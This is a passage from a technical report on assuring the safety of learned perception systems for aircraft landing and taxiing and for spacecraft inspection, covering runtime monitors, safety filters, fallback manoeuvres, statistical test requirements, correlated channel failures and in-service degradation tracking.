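The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The perception network had been trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. The limits were 7° of heading error and 1.3 m of sideways error. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which requires knowing only the aircraft's speed. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With a permitted failure risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the safe part of the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it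 braked, it would have left the safe part if it hadn't. Almost no alarms occurred in runs without a perception failure.

This is some of the best evidence that an alarm and a response can work together, but it covers an easy case. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and the simulation treats a stopped aircraft as safe even though it may be blocking a runway. The drone tests used a perfect monitor. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of conditions in service matches the calibration runs. At least 10 of those runs must contain a perception failure to guarantee a 10% risk, and at least 100,000 must to guarantee a risk of 1 in 100,000.

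The method also provides no way to return to normal operation after an alarm. That would be acceptable for a landing, where the recovery set is a steady climb away from the ground. In the earlier example, the planner would not use the camera's guidance to descend below 22.2 m, because a go-around started below that height would not clear the 10 m limit.

### Retreating from a satellite

A spacecraft near another satellite cannot simply stop, because both are orbiting the Earth and the distance between them changes even with the thrusters off. But some paths stay clear of the satellite without any thrust, so a spacecraft on one of them can lose its camera and engines without an immediate collision.

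Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, built this into a safety filter for small spacecraft inspecting a satellite. The filter does not switch controllers. It changes each thrust command as little as possible while respecting limits on distance, speed and the angle between the sensor and the Sun. For each limit, engineers write a function *h* that is positive while the spacecraft is safe. The filter then finds the command closest to the requested one that satisfies:

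rate of change of *h* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

The function α grows with *h*, so the safety margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must stop shrinking at zero. If *h* were a distance in metres and α(*h*) were 0.1*h*, the spacecraft could close at 2 m/s with 20 m to spare but only at 0.2 m/s with 2 m to spare.

Each spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg and can produce 1 N of thrust along each axis, so stopping from 1 m/s takes about 12 seconds and 6 m. A spacecraft can't brake if its thrusters fail, so another limit requires that it could coast for 500 seconds from any point without a collision. When fuel runs low, the system switches to a backup controller and stays on it. The backup controller steers the spacecraft into an elliptical path around the satellite that needs no further fuel.

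The researchers ran 2,000 simulations of five spacecraft, each lasting 500 seconds. Every run was safe when one central filter controlled all five spacecraft, compared with 90.95% when each had its own filter. The failures came from conflicts over keeping sensors away from the Sun while the spacecraft looked at each other, and they disappeared when the researchers removed the Sun limit. The main controller gave no commands in these runs. The researchers tried deliberately aggressive controllers only in separate demonstrations, so the 100% safety rate is weak evidence of how the filter would handle a badly behaved controller.

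A larger problem for this report's spacecraft example is that the filter assumes it receives the true position and velocity. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes exact measurements for a similar filter that controls where a spacecraft points. It leaves sensor errors to future work. That filter kept to its limits in 98.32% of 5,000 simulations, excluding a communication limit it was allowed to break. If the filter finds no acceptable command, the simulation passes the original one through, so a flight version would need a safer default.

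When perception fails, the spacecraft loses the estimate on which these guarantees depend. If the estimated velocity is wrong by 1 cm/s, the spacecraft will be about 5 m from its predicted position after a 500-second coast. The filter could then approve a path that is predicted to miss the satellite by 3 m but actually hits it. The developer should therefore add the largest credible estimation error to every required clearance, and choose the retreat using estimates made before the images became doubtful. The retreat is temporary, because 500 seconds is only about a twelfth of an orbit. Moving to the elliptical path afterward takes thrust and a fresh position estimate, which might have to come from ground tracking.

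In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026) extend the filters to a harder manoeuvre, capturing a tumbling satellite with a robotic arm. They turn European Space Agency guidelines for close approaches into limits for the manoeuvre. One limit keeps the spacecraft pointed at its target, which should help the camera, but the pose estimate can be wrong even when the target is in view. The evidence again comes from simulation.

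Current practice combines such filters with monitors of the learned component. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, call the monitors watchdogs and the filters or backup controllers guardrails. They flew a neural network that chose where a small satellite should point. The satellite was meant to point within 30° of a target direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the network turned it away from the target direction to avoid the Sun. When the researchers applied their watchdog to the flight data, they found that the network's predicted performance had begun to fall at about 900 seconds.

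The conflict between two known requirements developed gradually, which made it much easier to anticipate than a sudden mirrored pose, and a warning of 350 seconds would leave ample time for almost any response. The watchdog's separate score for unfamiliar inputs stayed low throughout, so an out-of-distribution alarm alone would have given no warning. The flight did not test perception, and Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrail results for a later paper. Their published flight results therefore do not show an alarm about bad camera data leading to a safe retreat.

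## Demonstrating that the whole system is safe enough

A few good simulations and one successful flight can show that a design works, but not how rarely it fails. The error budget set earlier allows a wrong position with no timely alarm on 1 landing in 100,000. Showing that a system meets this limit takes either a great many trials or other evidence that can replace them.

### How far failure-free testing reaches

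If a system fails with probability *p* on each landing, independently, the chance of *n* landings without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, which gives the 3/*n* rule. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 landings without a failure.

The resulting "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were worse than the target, a test this long would have had at most a 5% chance of producing no failures (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). People often misread it as a 95% probability that the system meets the target, but that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

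The test is also hard to pass. A system that fails exactly half as often as the target allows has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 landings without a failure. For a 95% chance, it has to be about 58 times better than the target. Each failure lengthens the test:

| Failures seen | Landings needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

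An airline could collect this many approaches by running the detector in the background on ordinary flights. A hundred aircraft, each making five landings a day, would take about 20 months. One simulator running 82-second approaches in real time would take about 285 days, and a hundred copies running in parallel would take less than three days. The obstacle for simulation is therefore showing that the detector fails as often in the simulator as it does in the real world, rather than finding enough computing time.

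Stricter targets are out of reach either way. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for about 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure. The argument covers black-box testing of any software, including neural networks. The paper makes an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 1.32 years instead of 1.14 million. A landing aid is somewhat similar because it handles one approach per flight, but each approach contains hundreds of images and takes much longer than a tenth of a second to simulate.

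They also ruled out extrapolating reliability from the improvement seen as each fault is fixed. In one program they examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, reaching the one-in-a-billion target would mean removing 23 bugs, and waiting for the last of them to appear would take about 340,000 years. Similarly, if a model's error rate halves with each of three retrainings, the trend is useful for planning, but it isn't evidence that the error rate has reached a level nobody has measured. Zhao and colleagues make the same objection to safety claims based on extrapolating how often human drivers have to take over from self-driving cars.

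The mileage count also applies to only one version of the system. *Certified Control* (2021) cites a figure of 275 million miles that self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. It adds that changing the code invalidates the statistics. Retraining a network is at least as large a change, so it should invalidate them too.

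Even for one version, 300,000 landings may contain far fewer independent trials. If the detector misreads certain runways every time because of their markings, for example, landings at the same runway repeat the same trial. If the test covers 100 runways and none causes this failure, the upper limit on the share of runways that cause it is about 3%, however many landings took place at each.

### Whether a monitor reduces the testing

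A common reply is that the detector doesn't have to meet the target alone. If it gives a wrong position on 1 landing in 1,000, and the monitor misses no more than 1% of those errors, dangerous errors occur on at most 1 landing in 100,000. Both figures look much easier to demonstrate than the target.

About 3,000 landings without an error would support the claim that the detector errs on at most 1 landing in 1,000. If a few errors occur, somewhat more landings are needed. But the monitor's 1% miss rate applies only to landings on which the detector is wrong. By the same rule, showing that the monitor misses at most 1% of detector errors takes about 300 errors, all of them caught. At 1 error per 1,000 landings, collecting 300 takes about 300,000 landings.

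If the detector fails with probability *f* on each landing and the monitor may miss a share *m* of the failures, the developer needs 3/*m* failures, which take an average of 3/(*fm*) landings to appear. This agrees with the earlier figure because *fm* is the original target. Making the detector better and the monitor worse, or the reverse, doesn't change the number of landings if *fm* stays the same. The monitor may make the aircraft much safer, but it doesn't reduce the number of landings needed to demonstrate that the system meets the target through ordinary operation.

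The saving comes only if the developer can cause failures instead of waiting for them. A simulator can produce 300 wrong positions in an afternoon by adding fog, glare or camera faults. But these have to resemble the failures that will occur in service, in roughly the same mixture. Suppose the monitor misses 0.1% of errors caused by bad images and 20% of those caused by unusual runway markings:

| | Errors from markings | Monitor misses |
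|---|---|---|
| Induced failures | 2% | 0.5% |
| Failures in service | 30% | 6.1% |

The test would comfortably support the claim, but the aircraft would have six times as many dangerous errors as its budget allows. A similar difference appears in the runway data. The image monitor of Dario and colleagues rejected nearly every image with heavy noise, but on ordinary images inside the ODD, even two monitors together caught only about a third of the errors.

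A developer who doesn't know the mixture can test each cause separately. If the monitor catches at least 99% of the failures from every cause, it catches at least 99% of any mixture of them. With ten causes, 95% overall confidence requires about 530 failures per cause, or 5,300 in all, which a simulator can easily produce. These tests don't cover failures with causes that nobody thought to simulate. Errors recorded on background flights are the best check for such causes, because an error that fits none of the ten categories shows that the list is incomplete.

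Small test sets leave failure rates highly uncertain. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor for a simulated self-driving car caught 29 of 31 perception failures that the car's own system had not flagged. That is a catch rate of 93.5%, but with only 31 failures, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 19%. Both misses occurred in situations that no rule in the specification covered, and a larger sample from the same simulator might not reveal any more about those gaps.

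### Using what engineers knew before the test

The 3/*n* rule ignores everything except the test. Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, lets assessors count earlier evidence without having to invent a complete probability distribution. They state only two things about the earlier evidence: a very good failure rate ε that the engineers were aiming for, and the probability θ that the system achieves it. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement. When the test shows no failures, the least favourable case is that the system either fails at rate ε, with probability θ, or fails just slightly more often than the target *p*. To be 95% sure of meeting the target, the developer needs roughly:

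*n* = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (*p* − ε)

For the runway detector, take a target of 1 in 100,000 landings and an engineering goal of 1 in a million.

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Failure-free landings needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence shortens the test by nearly three-quarters, but weak evidence doesn't shorten it. In the last row, an assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no test, so the whole claim rests on whatever justified the 95%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses the same approach and gets 69 million miles instead of 275 million for the road example, which matches the formula's result for 90% prior confidence. It also reports that if the cars had caused 43 deaths during the test, this approach would require 10 to 20 times more miles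 than the usual methods.

A prior confidence of 90% is hard to justify for a learned detector. It would require historical evidence that nine in ten detectors developed this way failed less than once in a million landings, and no such record exists. Zhao and colleagues expect the prior confidence to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, since engineers can verify those conventionally. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the fallback, and on how their failures relate to the detector's.

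### Failure rates that cannot be multiplied

It is always true that:

P(error and no alarm) = P(error) × P(no alarm, given an error)

The calculation goes wrong when the developer takes the second factor from somewhere else, such as the monitor's average performance over all conditions. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some situations are more difficult than others for any system. When one channel fails, the situation is probably a difficult one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. This can happen even when separate teams built the two channels and neither affects the other.

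In the following example, low sun makes 1 landing in 100 difficult for both the detector and the monitor.

| | Share of landings | Detector wrong | Monitor would miss an error | Both, as a share of all landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1% | 9% | 50% | 0.045% |
| Other light | 99% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.00005% |
| All landings | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.045% |

Multiplying the two averages in the bottom row gives 1 dangerous error in 100,000 landings. The true rate is about 1 in 2,200, or 45 times as high, even though the two failures are independent within each kind of light. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the true probability is the product of the two averages plus the covariance of the two difficulties, and developers seldom know that covariance.

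Experiments confirm the effect. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known one, in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average. Coincident failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% level. Butler and Finelli also consider a system that runs three versions once a second and takes a majority vote, where each version fails once in a million runs. They calculate that the chance of system failure per hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 without that assumption.

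A developer also cannot establish independence by testing. Suppose each of two systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then about a thousand times more frequent than they would be if the systems failed independently, but a 100-year test would probably not include one. Butler and Finelli write that such experiments can refute an assumption of independence at very low failure rates but never confirm it.

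### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is valid. The case came from work on the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut the reactor down.

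Littlewood and Rushby assess the simple channel by the probability that it can ever fail, rather than by how often it fails. They call a channel perfect if it never suffers a critical failure, however long it operates. A channel either has this property or lacks it, so the complex channel's failure on a particular occasion gives no information about whether the simple one is perfect. The probability that the complex channel fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. To be conservative, Littlewood and Rushby also assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

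Assessors also have doubts that affect both channels, such as a mistake in the shared safety requirements. Adding these as *C* gives:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

With their illustrative values of 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for the complex channel and 1 in 100 for the simple one, the bound is 2 in 100,000. If both channels improve to 1 in 10,000, their product drops to 1 in 100 million, but the bound stays near 1 in 100,000 because of *C*. If the assessors have only confidence limits for the two channels, they can multiply the limits and add the doubts. If they are 95% sure of one limit and 90% sure of the other, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they are 85% sure of the product.

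For a monitor that watches a complex channel, as in the landing example, the first term becomes the rate of failures in whatever the monitor and channel share, such as a camera. Suppose the detector gives a wrong position on 1 landing in 1,000, and 1 in 100 of those errors comes from a dirty lens that also defeats the monitor. The shared term is then 1 in 100,000, which uses up the whole budget. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for an analysis of how separate the sensor and its guard are, and cites reliance on similar input data as an example of what can undermine both.

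How much of this applies to learned perception depends on what "perfect" refers to. A proof such as the one CopilotVerifier produces can make it very probable that the code of an integrity check implements its rule correctly, but the rule itself accepts some wrong positions, for example when all four runway corners shift together. Littlewood and Rushby state that perfection is the wrong concept for the relation between a monitored property and the event it is meant to detect, because the property detects the event better on some occasions than on others. Its reliability has to be measured, which for a perception monitor again requires the 300 detector errors. The possibly perfect channel helps most where a simple rule on an independent sensor directly addresses the hazard. A minimum height from a radio altimeter is closer to this than any check on the image.

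Their cautionary example is American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40° per second as physically implausible and therefore a sign of a faulty data bus. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, the system reset the bus, and the pilots lost their main displays while trying to recover. Plausibility checks on a runway position could fail in the same way, because a violent gust can produce a real jump that looks like a perception error.

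Despite these limits, pairing a complex channel with a simple monitor is probably the most promising arrangement for certification. Littlewood and Rushby note that aircraft guidelines already suggested meeting level A with a level C operating channel and a level A monitor. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby outline the position that nobody can assure the accuracy of what a learned perception system reports, so assurance has to come from guards and defence in depth. The arrangement follows directly from this position.

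### What simulation has shown

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024), a NASA study, illustrates what careful simulation can contribute. It analyses an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway in the X-Plane flight simulator. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a simple controller steers based on these estimates.

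Each run takes about three minutes, which is too long to try every combination of conditions. A tool called SYSAI fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. In one analysis, unsafe meant straying more than 40 feet (12 m) from the centreline.

The tests revealed several weaknesses that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. One network, trained only on images from 9 a.m., did well until early afternoon but deteriorated after 2 p.m., when the aircraft began to cast a shadow on the runway. Another test compared two networks with a patch of dirt on the lens. The one that performed better overall failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the image, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. Each network also had its own region of inaccurate estimates, but tests of the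 whole system showed what testing the networks alone would have missed, that both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated the errors.

He and Schumann turned the findings into 28 rules for a runtime monitor. One switches to the second network when dirt appears in a critical area. Another raises an alarm if the aircraft stays right of the centreline and pointing right for more than ten seconds. At a taxiing speed of 5 m/s and a heading 5° off, the aircraft would move another 4.4 m to the right in that time. The alarm relies on the network's own estimates, so it would not sound if the network wrongly placed the aircraft on the centreline. The time-of-day rule also seems generous, as it permits operation until 2:30 p.m. although performance drops after 2 p.m.

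The study is good evidence of where this system fails, but much weaker evidence of how often. SYSAI is designed to search for borderline conditions, so the failure rate in its runs is not the failure rate in service unless someone reweights the results by how common each condition is. He and Schumann do not report the number of runs or the share of failures that the monitor caught. At three minutes each, 300,000 runs would take one simulator about 20 months.

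### From rendered images to photographs

A failure rate estimated in simulation is only as reliable as the simulated images are realistic. Satellite pose estimation has the longest record of measuring how performance differs between simulated images and photographs, largely because of SPEED+, a benchmark that researchers at Stanford and the European Space Agency released in 2021. Its training set has about 60,000 renderings of the Tango satellite. Its test set has 6,740 photographs of a laboratory model under soft light like that reflected from the Earth, and 2,791 under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. The benchmark made it normal to report results on both renderings and photographs, and networks that did well on the renderings often did badly on the photographs, as Park and D'Amico's network did in related laboratory tests.

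By 2026 the gap had narrowed a great deal. Church and Nikolian's best system, trained only on renderings, failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, or 0.14%. Treating the photographs as independent trials gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.22% on the failure rate. This improvement weakens the argument that synthetic training data can never be good enough.

For a safety argument, though, 0.22% per image is still about 200 times higher than 1 in 100,000, and the photographs are not really independent. They show one model of one satellite in one laboratory, so testing on them can't show what happens when a real satellite's insulation has discoloured or a panel has broken off. Researchers have also compared methods on the same photographs for years. Even if they don't train on the photographs, they tend to keep the methods that happen to suit them, which makes later scores somewhat optimistic.

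Real images could in principle calibrate a simulator, which could then supply the large number of test approaches needed. The developer would fly a set of approaches, reproduce each one in the simulator and compare the errors. This works well for common errors, but 3,000 real approaches without a failure show only that the real failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the simulator predicts 1 in 100,000, the flights can't show whether that prediction is correct or 50 times too low. The developer therefore has to calibrate against something more frequent than failures, such as the distribution of ordinary corner errors, and assume that rare large errors follow the same pattern.

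### What flights have shown

Torens and colleagues went further than most drone researchers by testing their monitors in flight. In October 2022, they made 12 flights over an airfield at Cochstedt in Germany to look for people near a landing site, using mannequins in two arrangements. On six flights, they deliberately broke a limit of the ODD by flying too high, too low or too fast, or by tilting the camera 45°. On another, they covered the lens with adhesive tape. The camera recorded 6,993 images, and the researchers labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects.

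| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall (the share of mannequins that the network found) both rose sharply when the researchers removed images taken outside the ODD. This is direct evidence from real flights that limits on height, speed and camera angle are worth enforcing. However, the team chose how badly the flights broke these limits, and the size of the gain depends on that choice, so a drone that rarely left its ODD would gain little.

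Even inside the ODD, the network missed about 1 mannequin in 8 per image. Several looks at the same landing site would help, but a mannequin that blends into the concrete in one image will probably do so in the next. In the taped-lens test, the edge amount clearly separated the blurred images, which all had values of 0.01 or less, from the others, which all had values of 0.1 or more. However, the test used only one strength of blur, and three layers of tape are a severe fault. The flights support the claim that the ODD limits separate good conditions from bad ones, but they don't show that an alarm leads to a safe landing, because the monitors were not connected to the autopilot.

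There is less evidence about whole approaches for vision-based landing. Durand and colleagues used a real-world test set from nine flights to check the network rather than to estimate a failure rate for the system. Even if each flight had been a complete approach without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 28%, far above the error budget.

Hobbs and colleagues tested a network in orbit that chose where a small satellite should point. It did not interpret images, but the work is still informative about test methods. The team first ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the flight processor connected to a simulator, and eight that added the attitude control board. The processor tests uncovered a mistake in how the software calculated pointing commands, and showed that the network was issuing them too often for the satellite to settle in between. Ten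 tests can't establish a failure rate, but these exposed problems that the team fixed before launch.

After the flight, Hobbs and colleagues fed the true starting conditions into the simulators and compared the simulated attitude with the real one. The two were usually within 5° of each other and differed most while the satellite settled after big turns. This is encouraging for simulations of spacecraft motion. The team skipped the stage that is important for cameras, in which robotic arms move a model satellite in front of a real sensor, mainly because their test involved no perception. A mission that relies on a pose network could not reasonably skip this stage.

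### Matching the evidence to the claims

No single kind of test is enough to show that the runway detector is safe. The table below divides the perception and monitoring claims into parts because each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The position is within tolerance inside the ODD | Background flights with a GPS reference at many runways; simulated approaches checked against them | Runways and conditions that the flights did not include |
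| The monitor catches the detector's errors | Real errors from background flights, plus several hundred induced errors for each known cause | Causes that nobody has listed |
| The monitor's code follows its rule | Mathematical proof, for simple rules | Whether the rule detects the hazard |
| The detector and monitor rarely fail together | Both measured on the same errors; analysis of shared sensors and data | Joint failures too rare to appear in the test |
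| The fallback is safe after an alarm | Aircraft performance data, simulations of the whole approach, and trials with pilots who do not expect the alarm | Emergencies with little fuel or no other airport in reach |
| Dangerous errors occur on fewer than 1 landing in 100,000 | About 300,000 independent failure-free landings, or fewer with well-founded prior evidence | Any later version of the model |
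| These claims stay true in service | Recorded positions, alarms and images, compared with a reference | Flights on which no reference is available |

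## Watching for degradation in service

Tests before approval measure how well the detector works in the conditions at that time. Once it is in service, someone has to check that it still works as well as the safety argument assumes. A runtime monitor can't do this, because it assesses only one image, or a few in a row. An engineer on the ground can compare thousands of approaches over several weeks, using information that the aircraft did not have in flight.

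A monitor that checks images one at a time can miss a slow decline that an engineer would find by tracking errors over time. If a lens gradually clouds over, the average corner error might rise from 0.6 to 0.9 pixels in a year without any one image looking bad enough to reject. The monitor may also reject hundreds of images in a foggy week even though the detector itself has not degraded. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) places long-term monitoring in the sustainment stage of a system's life.

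### What to record

EASA's objective SA-02 already asks developers to choose the data before approval. For the runway detector, each kind of record answers a different question:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Alarms and monitor scores | A change in the images or the detector; scores may shift before alarms become more common |
| Exits from the ODD | Whether the fleet still flies the approaches that the developer planned for |
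| Disagreement with GPS, inertial sensors or the radio altimeter | Errors, including those that raised no alarm |
| Use of the fallback | Whether alarms lead to safe go-arounds, and how much height each one takes |
| Images for later labelling | Why the other figures have changed |

The log must also include the number of approaches flown, which engineers need to turn a count of alarms into a rate. Recording the software version, the camera used and the date its lens was last cleaned helps them distinguish one faulty camera from a problem with the model.

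Storage mainly limits how many images can be kept. At 200 bytes per frame, the numbers for all 820 frames of an approach need 164 kB, while the same frames stored as uncompressed grey images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels need about 860 MB. A reasonable compromise is to keep all the numbers, the images from five seconds either side of each alarm, and a few random images from approaches without an alarm. Without the random images, engineers would never see a wrong answer that neither the monitor nor another sensor had flagged.

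A spacecraft has to be more selective. Each of these images takes about 84 seconds to send over a 100 kbit/s link, so the spacecraft can send only seven during a ten-minute pass over a ground station.

### Reference data that arrive late

When GPS is unavailable, engineers need another reference position, such as the touchdown point, to measure the detector's error. Suppose a survey after the flight locates that point to within half a metre, and engineers use the inertial sensors to work backwards from it along the approach. If the sensors' velocity is wrong by 0.1 m/s, the reconstructed position is off by another 0.8 m at 280 m before the threshold and another 9 m at 6,000 m. A one-pixel error by the detector shifts the estimated distance by about 2 m at 280 m and 800 m at 6,000 m, so the reference is barely accurate enough at the nearer point and more than accurate enough at the farther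 one.

Touchdown points are also a biased sample, because approaches that end in a go-around don't produce them. Suppose the detector is wrong on 100 of 10,000 approaches, and the monitor catches 90 of those errors and raises 110 false alarms. If every alarm leads to a go-around, 9,800 aircraft land, and the detector was wrong on 10 of those approaches. The error rate estimated from touchdowns would be about 0.1%, when the actual rate is 1%. Engineers need a separate reference for the go-arounds.

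For the spacecraft, ground teams can compute a precise orbit solution from tracking data some days after the approach. If the tracking of both spacecraft is accurate enough, this can reveal an error in distance but not a mirrored pose, because an orbit solution does not include the satellite's orientation.

The delay in receiving reference data also matters. If a fleet of 100 aircraft makes 500 landings a day and the data take five days to arrive, the detector handles 2,500 approaches before anyone can check the first.

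### Comparing recent images with earlier ones

Engineers don't need reference data to find out whether the images have changed. One method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

1. Choose a reference period, such as 500 approaches from the first autumn in service.
2. Reduce each approach to one number, such as the median edge amount of its images.
3. Do the same for 500 recent approaches from the same season.
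4. For every possible value, compare the shares of approaches below it in the two groups, and find the largest gap.
5. Flag a change if the gap exceeds 1.36 × √(2/500) ≈ 0.086, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm.

If 30% of the earlier approaches had a median edge amount below 0.05 and 42% of the recent ones do, the gap is at least 0.12, and the test flags a change. The cause might be haze, ageing lenses or a new destination.

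Using one number per approach avoids treating similar frames as independent. With all 820 frames from each approach, the limit would drop to 0.003, and the test would flag differences that don't matter. Testing many properties also causes more false alarms. With 20 independent properties, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% each time they are tested, so engineers should use a stricter limit for each property.

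### Detecting a rise in the alarm rate

Suppose the monitor normally raises an alarm on 2% of approaches, and engineers want to know if the rate has risen to 4%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 90% chance of detecting the rise. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 1.282, so the number of approaches they need is:

*n* = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 1.282 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 580

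In 580 approaches, they would expect about 12 alarms at the old rate and 23 at the new one, and they would act if they saw 18 or more. At five landings a day per aircraft, the fleet of 100 flies 580 approaches in just over a day, but a single aircraft takes nearly four months.

This calculation treats the 2% as known. If engineers have to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, they need about 1,240 approaches in each sample. They also have to wait until the end of the sample before deciding, because applying a 5% test after every approach and stopping at the first positive result raises the chance of a false alarm far above 5%.

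A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test lets them check after every approach. It keeps a running score that starts at zero and never goes below it. Each approach with an alarm adds ln(0.04/0.02) ≈ 0.69 to the score, and each approach without one adds ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ −0.02. The score tends to fall back towards zero if the alarm rate is 2% and to climb if it is 4%.

Suppose engineers act when the score reaches 4. Six alarms in 13 approaches would reach that score, as would ten in about 150. By a standard approximation, the test detects a rise in the alarm rate to 4% after about 400 approaches on average and falsely signals a rise about once in 10,000 approaches.

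A fleet-wide alarm rate can hide a local problem. If an airport with 1% of the traffic repaints its runway and its alarm rate goes from 2% to 50%, the fleet's rate rises only to about 2.5%. Detecting that rise takes about 8,000 approaches across the fleet. Ten approaches at that airport would produce about five alarms, so engineers should also track the rate by airport, camera and lighting.

### Why a steady alarm rate proves little

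An alarm rate counts what the monitor rejects, and it may stay the same while the errors that the monitor misses become more common. Suppose new runway markings make the detector place all four corners wrongly but consistently, which an integrity check cannot detect. For every 10,000 approaches, the figures could change like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with an alarm | 90 | 90 |
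| Errors without an alarm | 10 | 110 |
| False alarms | 110 | 110 |
| Alarm rate | 2% | 2% |

The dangerous errors have become 11 times as common, but the alarm rate is the same. Tests on image properties could also miss the change. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. Coats may barely alter the overall brightness or contrast of a street scene.

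To detect this, engineers have to check answers that raised no alarm. In the example, they could label a random 500 of the 9,800 approaches without an alarm. On average, they would find 0.5 errors before the change and 5.6 after it. If they act when they find three or more, they have about a 1.5% chance of acting when nothing has changed and a 92% chance of catching the change.

Labelling by hand can't show that the detector still meets its error budget of 0.001%. Even if none of the 500 approaches contains an error, the upper limit on the rate of missed errors is 0.6%. To check a rate as low as 0.001%, a computer has to compare the detector with GPS on every background approach, and people then examine the disagreements.

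### Indicators tied to claims

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety argument. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses such indicators. If one crosses its threshold, the claim may be false, even if there has been no accident. For the runway detector, they might look like this, with invented thresholds:

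| Claim | Indicator | Threshold for action |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Share of background approaches with a position outside tolerance, by airport | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Monitoring | Wrong positions without a timely alarm | Two in 20,000 approaches |
| Fallback | Height lost between the start of a fault and the climb | More than the 12.2 m budgeted |
| Maintenance | Share of approaches with reference data within a week | Below 95% |

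The monitoring threshold follows from the error budget. At the permitted rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one such error in 20,000 approaches is about 18%. One error could therefore be bad luck, although it still warrants an investigation. Two or more errors would be a good reason to stop using the detector, because the chance of that happening at the permitted rate is less than 2%.

Indicators can track assumptions as well as results. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing down what each learned component assumes about its sensors, delays and operating conditions, then revising this specification as evidence from operation accumulates. If the runway detector assumes that images arrive within 0.2 seconds, the share that arrive late is an obvious indicator.

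The right response depends mostly on whether engineers know the cause and can avoid it. If errors occur only at one airport or with the sun low ahead, restricting the ODD may be enough, provided the aircraft or crew can check the new limit. If nobody knows the cause, or the fallback is in doubt, the operator should stop using the detector everywhere. Losing a backup aid matters little on days when GPS works, so the operator can withdraw it on limited evidence. A spacecraft that stopped using its detector would hold at a safe distance.

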